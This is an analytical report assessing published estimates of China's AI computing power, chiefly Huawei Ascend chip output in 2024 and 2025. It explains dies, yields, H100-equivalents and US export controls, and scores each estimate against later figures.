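# How accurate have published estimates of China's AI computing power been?

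## What is being counted, and what can check an estimate

AI computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of specialised processors to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. These processors are called AI accelerators or, more loosely, AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs about half of the world's supply, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to Chinese buyers. Arguments about whether those controls work depend heavily on how much computing power China has despite them.

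No public register lists the chips that Chinese companies own or rent, and Huawei does not publish how many it makes. Research groups, think tanks, banks, market-research firms and US officials have offered estimates. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some may come from counting different things.

### Dies, chips, cards and servers

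A chip factory, or foundry, prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. In a September 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that people use "chip" both for a die and for the finished device, or package. A package holds one or more logic dies, which do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. Both sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense wiring. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power per package put several dies side by side. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one logic die, and its successor, the 910C, has two.

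*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper, describes a Huawei system built from the two-die chip. Each chip has two identical dies that share eight memory stacks. Each server holds eight chips, and the system has 48 servers, so the same machine can be counted as 48 servers, 384 chips or 768 dies. Press reports often count cards, the circuit boards that carry packaged chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pictures one for Nvidia's H100. For the chips that matter most here, one card usually means one chip.

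When each chip contains two dies, confusing dies with chips doubles or halves the total. Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of the company's Blackwell generation outside China at 6 million GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its AI chips). Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Epoch AI counts these shipments as 3 million chips in the methodology for its sales data. Estimates of 910C output based on a foundry's production can go wrong in the same way, because each 910C also contains two dies.

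Yield, the share of dies or packages that work, is the other big source of trouble. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die escapes them shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

An analyst working from the factory side multiplies wafers by dies per wafer, die yield (the share of dies that work) and packaging yield, then divides by the number of dies in each chip. Foundries rarely disclose yields, and an analyst who assumes a die yield of 30% when it is actually 45% will get an estimate a third too low, even if every other input is right. Yield falls as dies get larger. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of dies would work at 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's 910C, compared with 45% at 400 square millimetres. Huawei moved to dies of about 400 square millimetres for its next chip, the Ascend 950, and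 Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limits how many chips a firm can finish. A firm with a million good dies but only enough HBM for 200,000 packages can finish only 200,000, unless it redesigns the chip to use another kind of memory. Estimates that count only logic dies can therefore be too high.

### Stock, flow and four channels

An estimate can measure a stock, which is everything held on a given date, or a flow, which is what arrives over a period. Estimates of either kind can also count chips at different stages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, is meant to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data centre has switched them on, and it does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* instead counts dies and memory in the quarter when chipmakers used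 them, which is before the chips are sold. Two careful series can therefore give different totals for 2025 if some chips made that December reached customers in February.

China gets computing power in four ways. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side estimate in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds them up:

- legal imports, mostly from Nvidia with a small contribution from its rival AMD;
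- smuggled chips, usually more powerful models that US rules forbid;
- domestic production, led by Huawei, with about ten smaller firms behind it;
- capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad causes most of the confusion over scope. Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimates because the hardware never enters China and the arrangement is generally legal. ChinaTalk includes it, and it is the largest of the four items in its total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the company that owns it, so an American cloud firm's server in Malaysia counts as American even if a Chinese laboratory rents it all year. Estimates can also count a chip twice, for example when a company abroad rents a server to a Chinese customer and later ships it to China.

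### The H100-equivalent

Adding an Ascend 910B to an Nvidia H100 as "two chips" tells a reader little, since the H100 does about three times as much arithmetic. Most analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Each chip's score is its rating divided by the H100's. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100's "dense" rating as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a rating twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, and using it by mistake would halve every other chip's score.

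| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip | H100e for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 | 28,000–40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | 76,000–81,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 15,000 |

The Huawei rows are less certain than they look. Epoch AI found 16-bit ratings for the 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant, and doubled them to get the 8-bit range. For the same number of chips, the highest rating gives a total 43% above the lowest. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C and again assumed it was twice the 16-bit one. That assumption holds up fairly well. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports the chip's speed both in tokens (words or word fragments) per second and in tokens per second for each trillion operations per second.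 Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,504 trillion operations per second, or 0.76 H100e, which is the bottom of the range.

For the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits, the arithmetic is simple and the result misleads. Serving a language model has two phases. In prefill the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches from memory. In decode it writes the answer token by token, reading the model's weights again at every step, with little arithmetic per byte. Speed in either phase depends on which resource runs out first:

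attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

The H20 can perform 296 trillion operations per second and has 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), which took the bandwidth figure from Nvidia's specifications. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second and has 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, calculates that memory bandwidth stops limiting the H20 at about 74 operations per byte and the H100 at about 590. Decode at realistic loads falls below 74. At 50 operations per byte, the H20 performs 200 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 168 trillion, so the chip counted as 0.15 H100e is 19% faster. The two chips are equally fast at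 about 88 operations per byte, and at 1,000, which is in the range of prefill, the H20 stays at 296 trillion while the H100 reaches its full 1,979 trillion.

In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) estimated that the H20 would be more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, when Nvidia had only product samples. The bandwidth figures roughly support this for generating text (decode), but not at all for processing the prompt (prefill). An H100e total that includes many H20s will therefore be about right as a measure of arithmetic for training, but will greatly understate how many users China can serve.

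The direction of the error is less clear for the 910C. Epoch AI expects real performance to fall below the paper rating because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, agrees in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) and adds that the chips are less reliable. Yet in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, each chip handled 5,655 prompt tokens per second on the model DeepSeek-R1, against 6,288 for an H100 running common open-source software. That ratio of 0.90 is better than the 0.76 on paper, but it drops to 0.72 when the comparison is with DeepSeek's best published figure for the H800, a close variant of the H100. The 0.90 probably overstates the 910C's relative performance because Huawei helped tune the software for its chip, and it covers only one model and no training.

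The choice of measure can change an estimate considerably. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a new index that adds memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. IFP projected an American lead over China in computing power made in 2026 of either 21 or 49 times, depending on whether Blackwell chips are rated at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. Both figures assume no chip exports or smuggling.

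### The controls that moved the numbers

US rules changed which chips China could buy, and so what a given number of chips was worth.

| Date | Change in US policy | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and network speed stop sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with slower networking and nearly the same arithmetic |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits stop the A800 and H800 | Nvidia sells the H20 from February 2024, at 0.15 H100e against about 1 for the H800 |
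| December 2024 | Controls extend to HBM | Huawei turns to stockpiled, smuggled and domestic memory |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Legal sales stop; demand for smuggled and domestic chips rises |
| December 2025 | The administration decides to allow sales of the H200, worth about 1 H100e | Forecasts must guess how many will arrive |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 licences case by case | Orders exist that may or may not become deliveries |

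Because of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia could sell China more chips in a year and still sell it less computing power. The rules also determine whether a chip counts as a legal import or as contraband. An H800 could be legally imported in September 2023 but was contraband if it crossed the border that December. Chinese policy matters too. IFP notes that after Washington announced later in 2025 that it would approve H20 sales again, Chinese regulators banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to favour domestic ones. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its total because it was unclear whether they would go through.

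### How much weight later evidence can bear

Audited company filings are the strongest check, because a company knows its own sales and faces legal penalties for misstating them. They still need interpreting. The annual report of Cambricon, a listed Chinese chip designer, combines unit sales for all product lines, so an analyst has to subtract small chips meant for other devices. Unaudited company statements rank just below filings. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean they had been delivered or were running. Neither filings nor company statements give a unit count for Huawei's Ascend line, the largest item in Chinese production.

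A physical teardown can establish where a chip's parts came from. Epoch AI reports that engineers who opened a 910C found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and memory from South Korean makers. This is strong evidence against any model that assumes Chinese factories made all the dies. But a few teardowns cannot show how many chips were made or what share of a year's output had the same parts.

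Indictments commit prosecutors to dates, products and dollar amounts that they expect to prove in court. Until then they remain allegations. They may describe chips that were ordered but never delivered, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found. The sum of known cases, once proved, is therefore a lower bound. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes its own tally from six months of government records this way, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the total for verified Chinese computing systems the same way. Estimating the full total requires a model, and the result can change sharply with one new case. News of a single alleged plot, worth $2.6 billion, raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

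Customs data can partly check an estimate, because importing and exporting countries record the same trade separately. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling. But customs records give values in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires guessing their model and price.

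Market trackers such as IDC and Omdia, which sell regular surveys of shipments, deserve medium weight. They apply one method repeatedly to many vendors, so they are better on trends and market shares than on absolute numbers. Outsiders can see only part of their methods. Omdia's count of Amazon's chips for 2024 implies roughly a million of the older models, according to Epoch AI, while a SemiAnalysis chart implies about 200,000. Since two commercial firms can differ fivefold even over an American company that reports to shareholders every quarter, a tracker's figure for Huawei is not conclusive on its own.

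Press reports from unnamed sources are even weaker. The source may well have seen a real document, but readers cannot tell whether a number refers to a target, an order or a delivery, or whether two newspapers' reports came from the same person.

Later estimates by other analysts are the weakest check, unless they bring new data, because they often reuse earlier estimates. Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from outside analysts' estimates and relies on SemiAnalysis for the 2025 count of 910Cs. ChinaTalk then takes its Huawei counts from Epoch AI. Rough agreement among the three therefore adds little support for the number, since Epoch AI and ChinaTalk largely got it from SemiAnalysis.

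### The scoring rule

The score for each estimate is a ratio:

R = estimate ÷ later figure

An R of 1 means the estimate matched the later figure, 2 means it was double, and 0.5 means it was half. Where the later figure is a range, R is a range too. If the estimator gave an interval, the score also includes the interval's width and whether the later figure fell inside it. In most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median near 140,000, so a true figure one-tenth of the median would still have fallen inside the interval. A single result also shows little about whether a 90% interval was well calibrated, because a well-calibrated one should miss one time in ten.

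R deserves more weight when the later figure is independent of the estimate and both count the same thing over the same period. This report compares chip counts wherever possible, because a ratio in H100e mixes counting errors with conversion errors.

An American example illustrates the rule. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from data-centre evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million, so R is 1.8. The check is independent because Amazon was counting its own hardware. The definitions nearly match. Epoch AI allows about 10% either way for the date and the meaning of "landed", which puts R between 1.6 and 2.0, so the estimate was clearly too high.

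Nvidia's figures are harder to check estimates against. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with the 3 million behind Huang's statement, for an R of 0.85. Taking Huang's 6 million at face value would lower the R to 0.42. For the older Hopper generation, the model gives 4.3 million chips against Huang's 4 million, an R of 1.08, but this close match is only partly a test because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices in light of Huang's statement.

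## Huawei's 2024 output and the chips made by TSMC

There is no audited count of the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024, and no company total like Amazon's or Nvidia's. The only figures come from outside the company, and the highest is two and a half times the lowest.

The Financial Times published the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2024 output on 24 February 2025, citing anonymous sources. According to a summary the next day by the market-research firm TrendForce (2025), Huawei had produced 200,000 Ascend 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024, and planned to produce 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs in 2025. The newspaper focused on yield, reporting that nearly 40% of Huawei's latest chips now worked, up from 20% a year earlier, and that the production line had become profitable for the first time.

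Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data lists the higher figures. 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, reported about 400,000 shipments of the 910B, which Epoch AI repeats without explaining how the number was derived. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 450,000. Bernstein's July 2025 report on China's AI chips, *中国AI芯片大报告*, compares supply with demand and draws on "channel checks", meaning enquiries among suppliers and customers. The 450,000 presumably rests on similar enquiries.

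SemiAnalysis published the highest estimate on 8 September 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put 2024 shipments at 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs. Epoch AI attributes to SemiAnalysis a split of 450,000 910Bs and around 50,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis counted dies from Chinese and Taiwanese factories and worked out how many chips Huawei could finish with them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs*, SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel had forecast during 2024 that Huawei could sell about 550,000 910Bs that year, 22% more than the later figure of 450,000.

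For the 910B alone, then, the rival figures are 200,000, 400,000, 450,000 and 450,000.

### Epoch AI's revision

Epoch AI has used figures from both ends of the range. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a July essay for its newsletter, Blablová and Rahman (2025) wrote that Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 910Bs in 2024, compared with roughly one million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China that year. They thought inadequate volume was probably the most important reason Chinese developers still relied on Western hardware.

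In its 2026 methodology, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, and called the Financial Times figure a notable outlier. R for the essay is therefore 0.44 (200,000 ÷ 450,000). Epoch AI synthesized the later figure from other people's estimates, so R measures how much the group revised its estimate, which may differ from how wrong it was.

The change is larger when measured in computing power. At 0.28 to 0.40 H100e each, 200,000 910Bs equal 56,000 to 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2024 output at 180,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000. A million of Nvidia's H20s, the main chip it could legally sell in China that year, equal about 150,000. Huawei therefore added slightly more 8-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's legal sales did, rather than roughly half as much, as the old figure implied. The essay's comparison of 200,000 chips with a million made Huawei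 look much weaker than Epoch AI now thinks it was, though this doesn't defeat the essay's broader case, which also rests on Nvidia's better software.

The likely reason was already in the essay's endnotes. One endnote cites an estimate that TSMC had made and shipped more than 2 million 910B dies to Huawei's shell companies. In another, Blablová and Rahman warn that Huawei might miss its 2025 target because yields at its Chinese foundry were worse than the Financial Times had reported. They therefore knew of a large foreign supply of dies, but they did not ask whether the 200,000 included any of it.

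### What an estimate based on SMIC leaves out

That Chinese foundry is SMIC, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, the country's most advanced maker of logic chips. Accounts of the Financial Times report present its unit figures in the context of SMIC's production. UNN's *Huawei doubles production of AI chips* describes Huawei working with SMIC to relaunch the Ascend line on the foundry's N+2 process, a 7-nanometre technology. Tsai and Li, in the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia, repeat the newspaper's claim that Huawei accounted for over 75% of AI chip production in China. If the anonymous sources were counting only chips made by SMIC, readers mistook a domestic count of 200,000 for the total. This is an inference, and the sources may instead have meant all Ascend chips and been wrong.

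Many people made the same assumption at the time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treated the 910B as evidence that Huawei could design a stronger chip for SMIC to make. Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors* also listed the 910B as a SMIC product, though it briefly mentioned that Huawei seemed to be using a proxy to get an older design made at TSMC.

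To see how the assumption leads to a low number, take the factory inputs in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CSIS estimates that about 80 of the 910B's dies fit on a wafer. A source told it that roughly 20% of SMIC's were fully functional, which leaves 16 good dies per wafer. Ignoring losses in packaging, 200,000 910Bs would take

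200,000 ÷ 16 = 12,500 wafers a year, or about 1,040 a month.

CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre production at 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei's AI chips would have needed about 5% of that, or about 12% if Huawei had made 450,000, so SMIC's capacity did not rule out the higher figures. Analysts also had to guess what share of the wafers went to Ascends, and there were good reasons to guess low. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues explained that SMIC gave Ascends a small share because phone processors, which are smaller and yield better, made more commercial sense. In June 2024 the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz reported, according to TrendForce's summary, that SMIC had planned to make 500,000 910Bs a year but was falling far short, with yields near 20%, frequent equipment failures and a disrupted supply of spare parts. The evidence about SMIC alone therefore made an estimate of 200,000 chips quite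 believable.

Different yield assumptions could have produced the same spread in estimates, even with an accurate wafer count and no foreign dies. In November 2024 Reuters reported yields of 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). Both chips use the same die, so the two figures cannot both be die yields for the same production line. CSIS's industry sources rejected the Financial Times's figure of 40% and maintained that the yield was 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked with degraded performance. The same 12,500 wafers give 200,000 good dies at a yield of 20%, 400,000 at 40% and 500,000 at 50%.

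The foreign dies are the better-supported explanation because there is physical evidence that Huawei had them, and had enough of them to make SMIC's yield much less important.

### How the Taiwanese dies came to light

US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Blablová and Rahman write that reverse engineers later found that dies TSMC had made for the Chinese company Sophgo matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities, and it says it complied with the rules. By July 2025, TSMC was under an investigation that could end in a fine of more than $1 billion. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

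Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. They also went furthest on teardowns, reporting that the US government, the reverse-engineering firm TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They concluded that TSMC had made the dies for the vast majority of both chips.

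On 25 August 2025, four months after SemiAnalysis described the 910C result, TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had received a 910C and completed initial analyses of its components, and that it had analysed the 910B's package and die the year before. It kept the findings for subscribers and did not name the maker of the dies in its statement. Epoch AI's account of a 910C teardown supports SemiAnalysis on that chip, and the match with Sophgo's dies supports it on the 910B, but SemiAnalysis remains the only source for the claim that every sample contained TSMC dies.

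If that claim is right, it casts some doubt on whether the Financial Times figure counted only domestic chips. If SMIC had made 200,000 of about 500,000 Ascends, six in ten would contain TSMC dies, and five chips drawn at random would all contain them only about 8% of the time. Either SMIC made well under 200,000, in which case the newspaper's figure was not a count of domestic chips alone, or the samples came from batches that happened to use TSMC dies. The second is quite possible, since nobody drew these chips at random and SMIC's share was changing. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that SMIC's production ramp began in the third quarter of 2024, so chips bought earlier would mostly predate it.

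### The size of the die bank

The first widely used estimate of the die bank came from CSIS. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had manufactured more than 2 million 910B logic dies and that Huawei now had all of them. CSIS wrote that this, "if true", would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, but later in the same report it repeated the 1 million figure without that caveat. Blablová and Rahman also gave "over 2 million", but they were citing an existing estimate, so theirs is not a separate count.

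SemiAnalysis put the total at 2.9 million in April 2025 and at "more than" 2.9 million in September. 3DTested reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware and policy, put it at about 3 million. These figures are compatible with the officials' "more than 2 million", but using 2.9 million as the total instead of 2 million raises the estimate of how many chips Huawei could build by 45%.

Either total is large compared with SMIC's output. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to make 2 million dies. That is more than six months of its entire 7-nanometre production at the rate CSIS gave. Making 2.9 million would have taken about nine months.

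A Bloomberg report, reproduced on IEEE ComSoc's technology blog, gives another sign that Huawei was working from a stockpile. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei's production projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in inventory, but they did not say how many or who had made them.

### From dies to finished chips

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. Each 910C uses two dies, so at that rate 2 million dies would make 750,000 chips, not the usually quoted 1 million. If Huawei used all 2.9 million dies for 910Cs, it would finish about 1.09 million. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis divided the 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. This split uses every die (800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2.9 million), so it doesn't allow for packaging losses. If 75% of both chips survived packaging, the totals would be 600,000 910Bs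 and about 790,000 910Cs.

Reversing the calculation gives the number of dies that each estimate for 2024 requires. The table applies the 75% yield to both chips, which is probably too low for the 910B because it has one logic die and should be easier to package.

| Estimate for 2024 | 910Bs | 910Cs | Dies needed | Share of 2.0 million | Share of 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 200,000 | 0 | 267,000 | 13% | 9% |
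| 36Kr | 400,000 | not given | 533,000 | 27% | 18% |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | not given | 600,000 | 30% | 21% |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 | 50,000 | 667,000 | 33% | 23% |
| SemiAnalysis | 457,000 | 50,000 | 743,000 | 37% | 26% |

The highest output estimate would account for only 37% of the smaller die bank figure. Huawei could have built every Ascend in any of these totals without any dies from SMIC and still had more than a million dies left going into 2025.

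The officials' 2 million might include dies that never worked, because foundries normally sell whole wafers. CSIS notes that about 41.5% of Nvidia's chips were free of defects when the company moved them to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. Even at that rate, 2 million dies would include 830,000 good ones, more than the 743,000 that SemiAnalysis's total requires.

The die bank therefore removes the main reason for thinking that Huawei could not have made 400,000 or more. It does not show that Huawei made that many, because the die bank is just as consistent with 200,000. With logic dies plentiful, output in 2024 would have depended on how many had arrived by then, and on packaging capacity, memory and orders.

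### Other checks on the 2024 total

Without a count from Huawei, the main support for a figure of 400,000 to 500,000 is agreement among analysts, who are less independent of each other than their number suggests. Bernstein and SemiAnalysis have exactly the same figure for the 910B. They may have reached it separately, or the same suppliers may have talked to both. Even the Financial Times has printed a number that supports this range. According to Benzinga, it cited SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia sold twice as many AI chips in China in 2024 as Huawei sold 910Bs. Nvidia sold about a million H20s, which implies roughly 500,000 910Bs, but this adds no new evidence because it also comes from SemiAnalysis.

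Public tenders give a lower bound on Huawei's output. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* found that the state-owned operator China Mobile had sought more than 9,200 Ascend servers in two procurement calls. At four to eight chips per server, that is about 36,000 to 74,000 chips, or 18% to 37% of the year's output using the Financial Times figure and 8% to 16% using Epoch AI's. The lower shares seem more plausible for a single buyer, but the servers may not all have been delivered, and China Mobile may have spread its orders over more than one year.

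A better check comes from market share. IDC (2025) put Ascend's share of AI accelerator chips at 27% in 2024, presumably meaning the Chinese market. If Nvidia's million H20s had been the only other chips sold, a 27% share would mean about 370,000 Ascends:

0.27 ÷ 0.73 × 1,000,000 ≈ 370,000

Including other vendors' chips in the market total raises the estimate. With 200,000 Ascends, Huawei's share could not have exceeded 17%. IDC may have measured revenue instead of units, which would lower the estimate. Nvidia's reported sales of $12 billion would then imply Huawei sales of about $4.4 billion, or about 277,000 chips at the price of roughly $16,000 that Blablová and Rahman give for a 910B. The calculation depends on IDC's market share figure and an estimated count of H20s, so it is too imprecise to distinguish between 400,000 and 500,000 chips, but the result is well above 200,000 whether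 IDC measured units or revenue.

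## Huawei's 2025 output: 200,000 or 800,000

The highest estimates of Huawei's 2025 output were four times the lowest, which came from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified to a House subcommittee (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He also said that most or all of those chips would go to companies in China.

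Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler's superior, had used the same number about a week earlier. *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (TrendForce, 2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he applied it to all the advanced chips China could make, including those for AI training and smartphones. The number cannot be right if it includes phone chips, because SMIC gives most of its advanced capacity to phone processors, which are small, so many more of them than AI chips fit on a wafer.

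Kessler's version is narrower and more credible. He gave a ceiling on capacity, without splitting it by model, and did not specify whether capacity included chips that Huawei could build from dies it already held. News coverage mostly dropped these details. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) turned the ceiling into a statement that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" chips.

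### What the analysts expected

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910B and 910C chips in 2025 to customers including state telecom firms and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A week before Kessler testified, TrendForce cited that figure alongside Lutnick's 200,000.

Mizuho, a Japanese bank, expected more than 700,000 Ascends, according to research quoted by the hardware site Wccftech, even though it put SMIC's yield at only about 30%. Epoch AI reports that Bernstein expected 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 Ascends for the year, 653,000 of them 910Cs, which leaves 152,000 910Bs. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

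These four totals lie within about 15% of each other, yet the analysts disagreed about what was limiting Huawei's output. Bernstein named foundry capacity and advanced packaging as the probable bottlenecks for 2025. Mizuho named yield. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei had plenty of logic dies but too little HBM. Analysts who had copied one another's totals would probably have copied the explanation too, so the agreement is some evidence for the totals. However, the analysts may all have spoken to the same suppliers.

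The memory figures allow a rough consistency check. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung alone had supplied 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Even if every Ascend chip used eight stacks, as the 910C does, SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips for 2025 would need 6.4 million stacks and its 507,000 for 2024 another 4.1 million. The stockpile could have supplied both years and left about 2.5 million stacks, for which other Chinese chipmakers were also competing.

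Two lower forecasts were also published. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a plan for 400,000 chips, three-quarters of them 910Bs. In September Bloomberg reported a number that looked like less than half of SemiAnalysis's, though much of the difference arises because the two used different units.

### One million dies, about 700,000 chips

Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave two figures for 2025, both from unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans. Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs, and its whole Ascend line would use up to 1 million dies. A reader who takes the first figure as Huawei's total gets 300,000 chips. One who takes the second gets a million. Neither is right, because the 910B has one die and the 910C has two:

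dies = number of 910Bs + 2 × number of 910Cs

The 300,000 910Cs use 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into 910Bs, Huawei's total would be 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's estimate. Bernstein's mix of chips would need 1.05 million dies rather than 1 million, so the two estimates barely differ.

This conversion assumes that all of Bloomberg's million dies ended up in working chips. Bloomberg's sources said the projections accounted for yields, but not whether that included packaging losses. If packaging losses were not included, and 75% of packages of both chips worked, the rate industry sources gave CSIS for the 910C, Huawei would need 800,000 dies to finish 300,000 910Cs. The remaining 200,000 dies would make 150,000 910Bs, for a total of 450,000 chips instead of 700,000. Bloomberg wrote "up to" 1 million dies, so 700,000 is the upper end of what its figures allow.

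SemiAnalysis forecast 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.46 million dies, 46% more than Bloomberg's maximum of one million. This gap reflects an actual disagreement about how many 910Cs Huawei could finish.

JP Morgan estimated only the number of large dies that Huawei would get from SMIC, which it put at 600,000 to 650,000 for 2025. 3DTested suggests that this should be close to the number of finished processors, which would be true if Huawei made only 910Bs. If it made only 910Cs, the same dies would give at most 325,000 chips before packaging losses. JP Morgan also allowed six months from starting a wafer to completing a chip and two more for packaging and assembly, so wafers that SMIC started after April 2025 would probably not have reached customers that year.

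Huawei could have had enough dies to reach SemiAnalysis's total even if JP Morgan was right about SMIC. At 75% packaging yield, 805,000 chips in that mix need about 1.94 million dies. SMIC would have supplied 650,000 at most, leaving about 1.3 million to come from the TSMC die bank. Even on the highest estimate of 2024 output, the bank would have held about 1.26 million dies if it started with 2 million, or 2.16 million if it started with 2.9 million. The larger bank would have been more than enough, while the smaller one would have fallen short by about 40,000 dies, or 3%, which is well within the uncertainty of these estimates.

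### IDC's 812,000

The market tracker IDC made the first count after the year ended. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story from 1 April, reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, about half of the total from Chinese vendors.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | R (estimate ÷ 812,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | at most 200,000 | at most 0.25 |
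| Financial Times (Huawei's plan) | 400,000 | 0.49 |
| Bloomberg, converted from dies | 450,000–700,000 | 0.55–0.86 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 0.86 |
| Mizuho | over 700,000 | over 0.86 |
| Wall Street Journal | over 800,000 | over 0.98 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 0.99 |

According to a later IDC report, covered in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, which leaves roughly 500,000 for the second half. If IDC is right, Huawei had shipped about 50% more chips than the official ceiling for the entire year within three weeks of Kessler's testimony.

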